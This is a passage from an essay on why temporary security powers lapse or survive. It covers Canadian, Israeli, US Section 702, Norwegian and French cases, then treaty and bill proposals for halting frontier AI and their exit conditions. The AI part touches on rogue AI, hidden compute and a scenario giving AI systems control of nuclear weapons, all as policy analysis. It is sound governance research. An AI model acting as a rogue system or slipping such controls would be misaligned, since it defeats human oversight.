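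Rival control of the two chambers also makes renewal harder, because an opposition party is less likely to approve what the government wants. If the government's chamber approves 95% of renewals and the opposition's approves 50%, a renewal has a 47.5% chance of passing. Seven independent chambers that each approve 90% of renewals would make renewal about as difficult (0.9^7 is 48%). A single chamber with a reason to refuse can therefore lower the chance of renewal more than six chambers that usually approve.

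### A minority government in Canada

In 2007 Canada's House of Commons refused to renew two anti-terrorism powers that a Liberal government had introduced in 2001. In an investigative hearing, a judge could compel someone to answer questions about a terrorism offense, but prosecutors could use the answers against that person only in a perjury case. Preventive arrest let police hold a suspect for about 72 hours, after which a judge could impose conditions for up to a year.

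The two powers would expire on 1 March 2007 unless both houses passed a resolution extending them. By then Stephen Harper's Conservative government held only about 125 of the 308 seats in the Commons and needed support from at least one other party. On 27 February it asked for a three-year extension. The House of Commons of Canada's *Journals* (2007) record that the motion failed by 159 votes to 124. According to JURIST's *Canada House of Commons blocks extension of anti-terror provisions* (2007), the Liberals defeated it with the support of the New Democratic Party and the Bloc Québécois.

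Members voted almost entirely by party. According to the same *Journals*, the government lost a motion on the treatment of immigrants by 159 to 123 just before this vote, and lost one on a heritage committee's report by the same margin just after it. Tom Wappel, a Liberal who supported the extension, was the only member who changed sides between the immigration vote and the vote on the powers. Irwin Cotler, a former Liberal justice minister, voted on the other two motions but not on the powers. The outcome therefore depended much more on the positions of four parties than on the judgment of nearly 300 individual members.

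By February 2007 there had been no investigative hearings and no known preventive arrests (Bird and Valiquet, 2012, *Legislative Summary of Bill S-7*). Prosecutors had obtained an order for one hearing, in connection with the trial over the 1985 Air India bombing, and the Supreme Court had upheld the power to hold such hearings in that case.

The evidence on the powers seems to have had little influence on the vote. Majorities on both parliamentary committees that reviewed the powers had recommended extending them. *Fixing the Deficiencies in Parliamentary Review of Anti-terrorism Law* (Forcese, 2008) describes an acrimonious Canadian debate in which government members, and occasionally the prime minister, portrayed opponents as soft on terrorism. The opponents cited civil liberties, but the Liberals were divided, and some who had championed the powers in government wanted to keep them.

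A compromise was possible. The Commons committee had proposed limiting investigative hearings to attacks that might still happen, so that police could not use them for past crimes such as the Air India bombing, but the government's motion left the powers unchanged. The sunset clause now in the Government of Canada's *Criminal Code* (2019) lets members debate such a motion but not amend it. This makes renewal quicker, but members who would accept a narrower power have to choose between the existing one and none.

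Divided government very probably decided this case. No Conservative voted against the motion, so a Conservative majority would almost certainly have passed it in the Commons. Low use of the powers also helped, because the opposition could refuse renewal without taking away anything police had relied on. Forcese adds that police could still ask a court for an anti-terrorism peace bond, an older kind of order that restricts a suspect's conduct.

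Both powers returned in July 2013 with a new five-year limit, after the Conservatives won a majority. Parliament let them lapse again in 2018 and revived only preventive arrest the next year. That power, which police had never used, lapsed for a third time in June 2024 because no committee had reviewed it and nobody proposed an extension, according to the Department of Justice Canada's *Annual Report by the Attorney General of Canada Concerning Recognizance with Conditions*.

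### A tied vote in Israel

The Canadian opposition parties objected to the powers they ended, but most of the Knesset members who defeated a temporary law in July 2021 wanted Israel to have such a law.

The Citizenship and Entry into Israel Law prevents most Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza from gaining residency or citizenship by marrying an Israeli. The Knesset passed it in 2003, during a Palestinian uprising, and renewed it every year. Supporters consider it necessary for security and for preserving Israel's Jewish majority. Critics call it racist because it mainly affects the families of Arab citizens.

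In June 2021 Naftali Bennett became prime minister at the head of an eight-party coalition, ranging from his own right-wing Yamina to the Islamist Arab party Ra'am. The law came up for renewal a few weeks later. Benjamin Netanyahu, whom Bennett had just replaced, led a right-wing opposition that could easily have supplied the missing votes. He refused, saying that for all his respect for the law, "the importance of toppling the government is greater" (Kellman 2021, *Israel blocks renewal of law that keeps out Palestinian spouses*).

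Bennett offered his liberal and Arab partners a compromise that would have extended the law for six months and given residency rights to about 1,600 families. The opposition then made the vote a vote of confidence in the government. The Knesset split 59 to 59, and because a tie defeats a motion, the law expired that night. According to Al-Monitor's *Bennett government fails first Knesset test* (2021), two Ra'am members, Mansour Abbas and Waleed Taha, abstained, and Amichai Chikli of Yamina voted against. If any one of the three had voted in favor, the law would have been extended.

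The expiry changed little for the families. Ayelet Shaked, the interior minister, told her ministry to keep acting as if the law were in force because she intended to pass it again. Three rights groups went to court, and a judge ordered the immigration authority to draw up a policy. In February 2022 the authority let about 130 Palestinians over 50 exchange military permits for temporary visas, but about 13,000 Palestinian spouses were living in Israel on precarious permits.

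The Knesset passed a new version in March 2022 by 45 to 15. Ra'am and the left-wing Meretz party voted against their own coalition, while Netanyahu's Likud and other opposition parties voted in favor. The Times of Israel's *After coalition battle, Knesset reauthorizes ban on Palestinian family unification* reports that Shaked negotiated the text with Simcha Rothman, an opposition member who had long wanted tighter restrictions. The new law set quotas on humanitarian permits and let the minister cancel a spouse's permit for a "breach of trust" such as espionage. The Knesset extended it again in March 2024, by 26 to 6 according to Maki, the Israeli Communist Party.

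Under the classification used here, the Israeli case was an eight-month lapse followed by re-enactment. The Canadian case belongs in the same class, although its lapse lasted six years, a much more substantial result. In both countries, parties that had earlier supported a power blocked its renewal while they were in opposition. The Israeli opposition objected mainly to the government, so the law could return as soon as the two sides agreed on terms. Because ministers needed opposition votes, those terms were in some respects harsher than the old law.

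### Division under one party's control

A renewal can fail even without divided government. Republicans held the White House and both chambers of Congress when Section 702 lapsed in June 2026. Associated Press' *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire* (2026) reported that attempts at a short extension had "failed in bipartisan fashion" before the lapse.

Several obstacles hindered renewal much as divided government would have. Republicans had a Senate majority but fewer than the 60 votes usually needed to end debate, so they depended on Democrats. Republican leaders also could not count on all their own members, because members of both parties wanted officials to get a warrant before reading Americans' messages.

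The immediate dispute was over President Trump's choice of Bill Pulte, the head of a federal housing agency, as acting director of national intelligence. NOTUS's *Lawmakers Don't Know What Will Happen When FISA Goes Dark* reports that Democrats refused even a short extension over the choice, and that members of both parties had criticized Pulte as a partisan without intelligence experience. Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, wanted a guarantee that Pulte would not take the post. Warner generally supports Section 702, so his refusal was mainly about who would control it.

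This kind of distrust may be a useful check. Lawmakers often approve a power with a particular kind of official in mind, and a renewal vote lets them reconsider if someone very different is about to use it. But the objection disappears if the president picks someone else. By November, Warner and Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, were pushing for renewal again, according to *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026).

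Renewals can also pass under divided government. Government was divided in March 2020, when the last Patriot Act powers lapsed, but also in 2011, when Congress renewed those same powers twice, and in April 2024, when it renewed Section 702. Leaders of both parties supported renewal in 2011 and 2024, so having more veto players made little difference. To predict whether a power will end, it is more useful to know whether any group able to block renewal has a reason to do so than which party controls each chamber.

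### What division cannot do

The designers of a temporary power can choose its deadline, scope and reviewer, but not who will be in office at the deadline. A power that begins under a divided legislature may come up for renewal under a united one. Canada's opposition parties could block renewal in 2007 because no party had a majority, and they lost that ability at the 2011 election.

Even a divided legislature can reverse its position if one party changes its own. In September 2010, when the Conservatives still lacked a majority, the Commons gave preliminary approval to a bill restoring the two Canadian powers. The vote, recorded in MyParliament's *Bill C-17*, was 220 to 84, which the government could not have reached without other parties. An election came before the bill could become law.

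Supporters of a power can also hurry to renew it before government becomes divided. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November 2026 elections and will take control in January. Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, reports that Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, wants to attach a renewal of Section 702 to the annual defense bill before then. Although his party is about to gain control, Himes also wants Congress to act before January because a renewal early next year would produce "a very different 702".

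Divided government blocks good renewals as well as bad ones, much as a single senator ended the chemical-plant security program. Suppose a chamber that judges powers on their merits renews 95% of those a country still needs and 70% of those it doesn't. The table shows what happens when a second chamber must also agree.

| Who must approve | Needed powers renewed | Unneeded powers renewed |
|---|---|---|
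| One chamber judging on merit | 95% | 70% |
| Two chambers judging on merit, independently | 90% | 49% |
| One chamber judging on merit and one that refuses 40% of all renewals for partisan reasons | 57% | 42% |

A second careful chamber ends many more unneeded powers and few needed ones. The partisan chamber ends slightly more unneeded powers, but it also ends over two-fifths of the powers the country needs. Real opposition parties fall between the two, since they want both to hurt the government and to get policy right. The Israeli vote was near the partisan end.

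Governments that face frequent deadlock may also learn to avoid temporary powers. A prime minister who has lost one renewal for reasons unrelated to the power may insist on a permanent law the next time he has a majority.

### Legal substitutes

A law can give a minority of lawmakers some of the influence they would have under divided government, though it cannot make voters elect rival parties. Norway did this in March 2020, when Erna Solberg's minority government asked for six months of authority to set aside parts of existing statutes in response to COVID-19. Bloomberg's *Norway Parliament Grants Government Limited Emergency Powers* reported that the parties in the Storting, Norway's parliament, cut the period to one month and let one-third of the members overturn the government's decisions. All parties then supported the amended law.

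The government had to send every regulation to the Storting immediately, and 57 of the Storting's 169 members, just over a third, could stop it. If they declared in writing within 24 hours that they did not support the regulation, it never took effect. If they did so later, the government had to revoke it. They could also stop only part of a regulation. The government sent 32 regulations, and members stopped parts of five, according to the Storting's *Corona Act repealed* (2020).

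In April the Storting extended the law by a month. NewsInEnglish.no's *Emergency powers for one more month* (2020) reports that the opposition Labour and Progress parties provided the majority, which saw no need for the law after 27 May. Nobody proposed a second extension, and the law expired that day.

This is encouraging, but the minority's veto applied only to regulations, while the extension needed an ordinary majority. The law probably ended because a minority government could not renew it without the opposition, the Storting could legislate quickly by itself, and the first wave of the pandemic had subsided. Ministers also kept their powers under the ordinary infection-control law. The Norwegian case does show that a minority can use a veto quickly and selectively in an emergency. Members removed the provisions they disliked and left most regulations in place, which they could not have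 done if their only choice had been to accept or reject the whole law.

A law could require minority consent for renewal in several ways. The simplest is a two-thirds requirement, but a large enough governing party can meet it alone, as it can with South Africa's 60% rule. A law could instead require the support of a quarter of the members outside the governing parties. In a parliament of 100 members, a government with 60 seats would then need ten opposition votes, and one with 70 seats would still need eight.

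Such a rule would need to define the opposition carefully. Otherwise, a governing party could have a small allied party stay formally outside the government and supply the votes. Like any high threshold, the rule would also let opposition members trade their votes for unrelated favors.

Lawmakers can also require the approval of two bodies that voters choose at different times or in different ways. Two chambers elected on the same day by the same method will usually have similar majorities, so requiring the second one's approval adds little. American senators serve six-year terms, and only about a third of them face election every two years, when the whole House does. Germany's upper house consists of delegates from state governments, and the states hold their elections on different dates. These arrangements make it more likely, but not certain, that rival parties will control the two chambers.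 They did not stop Germany from making its 2002 intelligence powers permanent. Even an unelected chamber can be an obstacle if the government does not control it. The House of Lords stopped the British plan for 42-day detention after the Commons had approved it.

The timing of the deadline can also help. Prospect's *Coronavirus and parliament* (2020) notes that the US Sedition Act of 1798, which made some criticism of the government a crime, expired on the last day of John Adams's presidency. His party, the Federalists, had used the Act against its opponents, and the expiry date kept it from passing to his successor and rival, Thomas Jefferson. Congress did not pass another sedition law until 1918.

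A modern law could set its deadline a few months after an election and forbid earlier renewal. This would stop outgoing members from extending the power in order to prevent their successors from reconsidering it, as some members of Congress now hope to do with Section 702. In countries without fixed election dates, the deadline could be tied to the opening of a new parliament. Either way, voters would have a chance to bring in a different party before the decision, though they might not do so.

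A legislature that can pass any of these rules by an ordinary majority can usually repeal it the same way. A government with 60 of 100 seats could abolish a minority's right of consent one day and renew the power the next. It would have to do so openly, and some of its own members might refuse, so the rule would still make renewal harder. Firmer protection requires putting the rule in a constitution that a simple majority cannot amend.

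## What continues after a power expires

Officials may be able to keep using a power even after opponents block its renewal. Section 702, the American power to collect foreigners' communications without individual warrants, expired on 12 June 2026. Almost six months later, intelligence agencies are still collecting messages under it.

Agencies obtain the messages from American phone, email and cloud companies. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) cites an official estimate of 349,823 targets in 2025, and the government says that more than 60% of the president's daily briefing relies on the results. British police, by comparison, used 28-day detention on 11 people.

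### How Section 702 lapsed

The 2024 renewal extended Section 702 by two years, to 20 April 2026. House leaders tried to extend it again for five years and then for 18 months, but Republicans who wanted stronger privacy protections blocked both attempts, as McDaniel (2026) reported. On 17 April Congress agreed to extend it by ten days.

On 29 April the House passed a three-year renewal. To win over members of his own party, Speaker Mike Johnson had attached a ban on any future digital dollar. Some members feared such a currency would let the government watch what people buy. NPR's *House extends a controversial spy tool, but Senate path is unclear* (2026) reported that John Thune, the Senate's Republican leader, had repeatedly called the ban unacceptable. The next day both chambers instead extended the deadline by about six weeks, to 12 June. The House voted 261 to 111 for the extension,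 according to The Washington Times (2026).

Congress then seemed to be nearing a three-year deal with moderate reforms, but it fell apart in the dispute over Bill Pulte's appointment, according to Michigan Public's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026). On 5 June the Senate refused to take up a long renewal. Silverio's *Democrat Pushes GOP Leadership To Renew Warrantless Spying* (2026) counted seven Republicans among the opponents, so two factions with different complaints together had enough votes to block it.

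On 11 June the House rejected even a short extension to 2 July. House leaders had used a fast procedure that requires two-thirds of the votes, so they needed dozens of Democratic votes but got seven. Nineteen Republicans also voted no. Members then left Washington, and at the end of 12 June Section 702 was automatically repealed under the 2008 law that created it.

### Why collection continued

Under Section 702, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court reviews certifications rather than individual targets. The attorney general and the director of national intelligence write each certification, which sets out how agencies will choose targets, handle Americans' information and search what they collect. The court can approve it for up to a year. The government then sends companies directives, which are orders to help with the collection.

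The court approved the current certifications on 17 March 2026, according to the Brennan Center's *Section 702 Surveillance Will Continue Until March 2027* (2026). The certifications therefore had 278 days left when Section 702 expired.

A savings clause in the *FISA Amendments Act of 2008* covers those 278 days. Under it, any order, authorization or directive issued under the expired power "shall continue in effect until the date of the expiration" of that document. The old rules still apply to the collection, the court can still enforce directives, and the companies are still protected from lawsuits. Agencies can apparently keep adding targets, because the certifications approve a method of choosing targets rather than a fixed list of people. Collection can continue until about 17 March 2027.

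The two spring extensions therefore did not prolong collection. The certifications would have run to the same date if Congress had let Section 702 expire on 20 April.

The savings clause for the three lapsed Patriot Act powers is narrower than the Section 702 clause because it covers only old cases. It has no fixed end date, but it matters less each year as those cases close. The Section 702 clause lets the whole program continue in full, but only for a limited time.

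Some lawmakers doubted that companies would continue to cooperate. Rick Crawford, the Republican chairman of the House Intelligence Committee, told the U.S. Congress that expiry would lead into "uncharted territory". He warned that companies might refuse directives or sue, and that agency staff might hesitate to use an expired power for fear of personal liability.

The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) gives reasons to think the risk was small. The companies' legal protection survives the repeal, and the court can still order a company to comply. A company that refuses risks being held in contempt and fined $250,000 a day. Glenn Gerstell, a former general counsel of the NSA, told NPR that the lapse was clearly not "a horrific risk", but that it was irresponsible to accept any risk Congress could easily have avoided.

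### The Protect America Act precedent

A court had already ruled on a similar lapse. Congress passed the Protect America Act, a temporary forerunner of Section 702, in August 2007 and let it expire in February 2008. Yahoo had refused to obey a directive issued under the Act, and the government asked the surveillance court to force it to comply. The Act had expired by the time the court ruled, so the court first had to decide whether it still had authority over the case.

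The Protect America Act had its own savings clause, under which existing authorizations and directives would "remain in effect until their expiration". The court concluded that the clause preserved both the directives and the court's power to enforce them, and ordered Yahoo to comply. A higher court upheld the order without discussing the question of authority, so the precedent is a little weaker than it first appears. But the newer clause Congress wrote for Section 702 expressly preserves the court's authority, which the old clause did not mention.

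Congress went further when it replaced the Protect America Act in July 2008. The new law let an old authorization continue past its end date until the court ruled on a new certification, provided the government applied for that certification in time. Agencies could therefore move from the expired law to its successor without a break in collection, even though the first law had expired almost five months before Congress replaced it.

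A government can also plan for a lapse. In April 2024, shortly before an earlier deadline, the Biden administration obtained a new court approval for Section 702. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) objected that the surveillance could now continue even if Congress refused to renew the law. The program needs court approval every year, so the timing may have been routine. Still, an agency that obtains a one-year approval just before a deadline can expect to use it for almost a year afterward.

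Congress could prevent this by capping the extra time. For example, it could let certifications outlast the statute by no more than 60 days, which would give agencies time to wind down important operations. Under that rule, collection would have ended on 11 August 2026.

### After March 2027

Once the certifications run out, the government will generally need a separate court order for each target whose communications it wants to collect inside the United States. Officials will have to show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. Many current targets would probably not meet that test, since Section 702 did not require it. Even if government lawyers filed 100 applications every working day, they would need about 14 years to cover the targets of 2025.

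Agencies would still have some other ways to collect intelligence. The attorney general can approve surveillance without a court order for up to a year, but mainly of communication channels that only foreign powers use. The NSA can also intercept many foreign communications outside the United States under a long-standing presidential order.

Six days before the lapse, Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley, the Republican chairmen of the Senate's intelligence and judiciary committees, asked the administration to look for other ways to collect the same intelligence and, if necessary, to draft an executive order authorizing surveillance. Such an order might not be legal where FISA requires a court's approval. If it were legal, the president could replace an expired power without a vote in Congress.

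Crawford told the House that after the lapse, agencies could still search the messages already in government databases, though the information would grow steadily more out of date. The NSA's published rules have generally let it keep unreviewed messages for about five years after a certification expires, so some could remain searchable into 2032.

These searches are the use of Section 702 that many critics most want to restrict. The FBI's reported searches for Americans' information fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025. Jamie Raskin, the senior Democrat on the House Judiciary Committee, doubts the recent figures. He told the House that the FBI had built a system for reviewing Americans' data that evaded the 2024 rules, and that the bureau did not know how many searches it had run. The court opinion he relied on was still secret. If he is right, ending collection would leave these searches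 running and poorly counted.

### Attempts to restore the power

Congress lost interest after the deadline passed. In Roll Call's *Where has all the FISA fire gone?* (2026), published a month after the lapse, Valerie Yurk attributed this partly to continued collection under the program. Derrick Van Orden, a Republican representative, told her that the program was "sort of dark, it's not really dark". President Trump had also made renewal harder on 17 June by refusing to approve it unless Congress also passed his election bill.

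Efforts to restore Section 702 through the annual defense bill resumed after the November elections. The director of national intelligence, the attorney general and the director of the CIA wrote to Congress asking it to restore the power. Himes wanted a vote before Democrats take control in January, but said that if this failed, "we'll do something in the first quarter".

Opponents also see the new Congress as an opportunity. Ron Wyden, a Democratic senator who has long sought a warrant requirement, told Sledge that he had never felt so close to real reform. Demand Progress' *Privacy Advocates to Congress* (2026) announced a letter from that group and 26 others asking leaders to keep Section 702 out of the defense bill and any other bill that Congress has to pass.

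On 18 November, House and Senate negotiators were still working on the defense bill's final text and had not settled whether to include Section 702. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*, published on 4 December, still treated the question as open. The House had passed its own version by only 216 votes to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). Including the disputed surveillance power could reduce support for the final bill, although compromise versions usually attract more votes from the minority party.

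The savings clause has also changed which Congress is likely to decide. The statutory deadline in June came under a Republican Congress, but collection will not stop until a Democratic one is in office. Supporters of a warrant requirement therefore have good reason to wait.

### A broad and heavily used power

Of the five features linked with expiry, Section 702 had only default termination. It was broad and heavily used, and one party controlled the White House and both chambers of Congress. The independent oversight board had published a favorable staff report two months before the lapse. Judged by the other four features, Section 702 would have seemed one of the American surveillance powers least likely to end next.

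Default termination was probably essential, because opponents had enough votes to block a renewal but far too few to pass a repeal. Two narrow, little-used powers, roving wiretaps and the lone wolf power, lapsed during a similar deadlock in March 2020. Since deadlock has also ended broader, more heavily used powers, narrow scope and low use may matter less than those two cases suggested.

The savings clause may have made the lapse easier to accept. Before the vote, the Brennan Center assured members that surveillance would not "go dark", and Raskin repeated the point in the House. A member who voted no could tell voters that agencies would lose nothing for nine months. If collection had been about to stop at midnight, with the World Cup starting in American cities that week, more members might have voted for a three-week extension.

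The clause alone cannot explain why the power lapsed, because Congress faced almost the same situation in April 2024. The court had approved collection well past that deadline too, yet Congress renewed the power within hours of it. The dispute over Pulte was new in 2026. The clause probably explains more about why the lapse has lasted than why it began, since neither side has had to give way to keep the intelligence coming.

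This also complicates Lauenroth's argument that an expiry date gives Congress bargaining power. Members who want a warrant requirement can threaten to withhold renewal, but the threat is weak while collection continues and will become much stronger in March 2027.

The lapse of Section 702 does not yet count as a lasting one. If Congress restores the power before the certifications run out, agencies will never have stopped collecting, and the case will be very weak evidence that a legislature can take away a power its intelligence agencies rely on.

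### France's replacement law

A power can also continue past its deadline because lawmakers write a similar one into ordinary law. The replacement can be milder than the original, but it may last much longer than an extension under a savings clause, which preserves the old power exactly, usually for a limited time.

France declared a state of emergency on the night of 13 November 2015, during terrorist attacks that killed 130 people in and around Paris. The interior minister could confine people to their homes, and local representatives of the government could order searches, both without a judge's approval. Parliament extended the emergency six times, and it ended on 1 November 2017.

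When a French state of emergency ends, the measures taken under it end too, because French emergency law has no savings clause of the American kind. Every house arrest would therefore have stopped the day the emergency ended. President Emmanuel Macron's government had argued that the country could not safely leave the emergency without new powers, and on 30 October, two days before the emergency ended, Macron signed a law that provided them.

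| Under the state of emergency | Under the 2017 law |
|---|---|
| House arrest for up to 12 hours a day, with up to three daily visits to a police station | A ban on leaving an area at least as large as the person's municipality, with at most one daily visit to the police |
| Searches without a judge's approval | Searches with a judge's approval |
| Use against threats to security and public order in general | Use only to prevent terrorism |

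The changes were substantial. A person confined to a town can usually keep a job and see family, and a judge can refuse a weak request for a search. Limiting the powers to terrorism also mattered, because in 2015 the government had used emergency house arrest against about two dozen climate activists before a summit in Paris. Police carried out more than 4,000 searches during the emergency, but far fewer under the new search power.

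Human rights groups still accused the government of making the emergency permanent. The minister could restrict the movements of people who had not been convicted of anything, and no longer needed an emergency to do so. Under the classification used here, the movement restrictions are a close but milder substitute for house arrest. The new searches are harder to classify because they require a judge's approval, and the lack of that approval was much of what made the old power exceptional.

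The main replacement powers were due to expire at the end of 2020 under their own sunset clause. Parliament extended them to July 2021 and then made them permanent. The power to confine a suspect without trial thus moved from an emergency law to a temporary law, in a milder form, and then to a permanent law, where it is harder to end.

### A checklist for judging expiry

The statute alone doesn't show whether a power has really expired. The table applies five tests to Section 702 and to the NSA's second phone-records program, whose legal authority lapsed in March 2020.

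| Test | Phone-records program after March 2020 | Section 702 in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal authority: can officials start using the power again without a new law? | No | No, once the current certifications expire |
| Current orders: do any remain in force? | The NSA had already stopped collecting | Yes, until about 17 March 2027 |
| Stored data: can officials still use what they collected? | The NSA had deleted the call records | Yes |
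| Staff and equipment: could the work resume quickly? | The NSA had closed the program | The work has not stopped |
| Substitute powers: can officials get much the same result another way? | Only in part, through narrower requests for records | Only in part, unless Congress or the president creates a replacement |

The phone-records program comes close to passing every test, while Section 702 has so far ended only formally. The French emergency would do well on legal authority and current orders but badly on substitutes. Anyone who checked only whether the emergency had ended on time would therefore miss its main weakness.

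Some of the tests do not require an immediate end. Someone who wants to sue over illegal surveillance may need the stored records as evidence, so a law could require them to be sealed instead of destroyed at once. An agency also needs some staff to close a program properly. But if it keeps a complete team and working equipment for years, lawmakers can restore the power in a day, and officials will have a strong incentive to ask for it back.

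The public can usually check the statute and look for substitutes, but it can't count secret orders or confirm that an agency has deleted its data. Independent reviewers could do both if their access to the records doesn't expire with the power. A law could require one report on the deadline and another a year later, when any remaining orders should have run out.

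## How proposed AI controls are meant to end

Unlike Section 702, most proposals for temporary control of AI have no expiry date, because their supporters want the limits to last until AI is safe enough and cannot yet define what that means. They can copy little from earlier treaties. Finke reviewed eight agreements, on subjects from warships to the ozone layer, and found that none specifies when the treaty has achieved its purpose and should end as a whole. Their exit clauses mainly cover countries that want to leave before then.

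### A five-year agreement

Finke recommends an expiry date anyway, mainly as a deadline for agreeing on conditions. He imagines a five-year agreement between China and the members of NATO that caps the computing power developers may use to train a model. During those five years, a new organization would propose conditions for relaxing the cap, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the signatories accepted the conditions, the agreement would enter a new phase, and they would raise the cap in steps as the world met the conditions. If they could not agree, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end.

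The model for an AI agreement is the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer. Its members agreed to do research because they did not yet know enough to commit to cutting ozone-depleting chemicals. Finke argues that an AI agreement would need limits from the first day, because AI advances much faster than the ozone layer thinned.

He judges possible exit conditions by four criteria, given here in the order he ranks them. Accuracy means a condition tracks the real danger, even when companies or governments try to manipulate it. Preservation of sovereignty means a country can still leave if its view of AI changes, since a country that can't leave is more likely to cheat. Verifiability means signatories can tell without dispute whether a condition has been met. Precedent means similar conditions have worked in earlier treaties.

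| Condition for loosening the limits | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Progress in safety research and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| Creation of a global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |

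A fixed end date does badly on Finke's most important criterion, because the danger may be as great on the last day as on the first. Lobbyists also know in advance when to press governments, and developers know when to be ready to race. But everyone can tell when the date has arrived, and governments have signed many treaties with end dates.

The ratings are Finke's judgments alone, and some seem generous. He gives the absence of incidents a medium rating for accuracy, although he warns that someone who wanted to keep the limits could stage an incident. He also doubts that a good record with restricted systems is much evidence of how unrestricted ones would behave.

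Any signatory could withdraw on four months' notice, citing extraordinary events. The notice period is based on the fastest construction of a frontier data center so far, which took about four months. Finke worries that a country outside the agreement could buy enough chips to train a model at the cap and begin to build a data center. A signatory that gave notice at once could still stay ahead. If no outsider had a realistic chance of catching up, he would leave out the withdrawal clause.

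Such a short notice period weakens the five-year term. If the United States gave notice in the second year, China would probably prepare to leave as well, and the agreement could collapse long before its end date.

### Treaties with no end date

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would have unlimited duration. They want it to last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous, and suggest what governments might require before lifting the limits:

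- a field of alignment research (the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend) that has been solving its problems for years
- an established consensus that its methods would work on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at all cognitive tasks
- strong controls on the misuse and spread of AI
- a globally monitored AI project that proceeds with caution.

Leaders could add other requirements, such as dealing with unemployment or the concentration of power. The draft's article on duration includes none of these conditions, so governments would still have to agree on them.

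A country could leave the treaty on 12 months' notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and its advanced chipmaking equipment. Even after it left, if it tried to build superintelligence, members could respond with sanctions, sabotage or, as a last resort, military strikes.

Loosening the limits would take consensus on an executive council whose first members would be the United States and China, so either country could block the change. The council would hold a review conference every three years, but the limits would continue if the conference achieved nothing.

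*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a related text accompanying the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would also last indefinitely but spreads power more widely. A majority of a 15-member council could change the training cap, while any member country could block an amendment to the treaty's main text. Emergency changes to the cap, however, would end by default. The agency's director could make one immediately to meet a security risk, but it would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

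Scher and colleagues concede that a five-year pause might substantially reduce the risk, but they think it might not be enough. They would rather plan for a long halt, which leaders could shorten if they later judged it safe. Barnett and Scher also want a halt to last until researchers have justified confidence in safety, which could take decades. Shortening a halt may be harder than it sounds, because under the draft treaty both the United States and China would have to agree.

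*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a less restrictive treaty. National AI safety institutes would audit models above a compute threshold, and governments would have to pause work on any model that an institute found unacceptably dangerous. The recommendations set no term for the treaty and no maximum length for a pause. Work could resume once the institute was convinced the risk was acceptable.

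That test may be hard to pass. Scholefield and colleagues quote the British institute's view that evaluations cannot currently "act as a 'certification' function". If auditors can find dangers but cannot rule them out, they have good grounds for starting a pause but much weaker grounds for ending it. They would have to accept some uncertainty or continue the pause until the science improved.

### A target of 2040

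*AI 2040*, a plan published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, describes a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. They move nearly all AI chips into data centers that both can inspect, and they gradually raise a shared limit on AI capabilities. In the mid-2030s they pause for several years at systems about as capable as the most brilliant people and use those systems to work on alignment. Axios' *First look* quotes Thomas Larsen, one of the plan's six authors, as wanting development to take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

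The year 2040 is a target rather than an expiry date. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote small parts of the plan, gives three main reasons to finish within a decade or two:

- Agreements between rivals tend to break down.
- A government might hide about 1.5% of its own AI chips and, after more than ten years, use them to build a dangerous system.
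- Better chips and algorithms would eventually let a university laboratory train what now takes a giant data center.

But he would not hurry the last step, to superintelligence. If AI systems that people could trust advised that getting it right would take until 2100, he thinks people should wait until then.

By then, according to Astral Codex Ten, people would have given the trusted AI systems final control over things like nuclear weapons, while human leaders kept making ordinary policy. By the standard applied to security powers, this would be closer to replacing a power than to letting it lapse for good, because one central authority would take over from another.

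The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan has no procedure for deciding what to allow. In the scenario, a Chinese company finds a way for AI systems to keep learning while in use. American regulators want to ban it, Chinese regulators don't, and the two presidents bargain and shout until they agree. One of the plan's authors replied that they had debated how much structure to impose, and that muddling through case by case would still be a significant improvement on the present. That may be true, but it also leaves the end of the limits uncertain, because no rule would settle the matter if the United States wanted to raise the ceiling and China refused.

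### National projects and bills

Hastings-Woodhouse lists seven safety features for a single American AGI project, and none of them is an end date for the project. But her plan applies something like default termination to the AI models. Before training a model, using it internally or giving it access to more systems, engineers would have to present evidence of safety to a board, and the work would stop unless a supermajority voted to continue. A junior engineer could also halt a training run immediately. Longer halts would need approval from more senior people, and the board would have the final say on when to resume.

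These rules could stop dangerous work quickly, but they would leave the government in control of AI even if the board never approved another model.

The Sanders and Casar bill would end its pause once the new agency was ready to regulate. The agency's readiness would be easier to verify than the safety of AI, but it would depend on how fast officials write rules. The agency would continue to license developers after the pause ended.

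Another bill does have a sunset clause. U.S. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in September 2025. It would require the Energy Department to set up a compulsory testing program for advanced AI systems. According to the bill-tracking site LegisTrack, the program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it, and officials would have to draw up a detailed plan for permanent federal oversight. The sunset clause would sensibly give Congress time to learn before choosing permanent rules, but it would not guarantee that federal control ended. The bill will die with the present Congress in January 2027 unless both houses pass it first.

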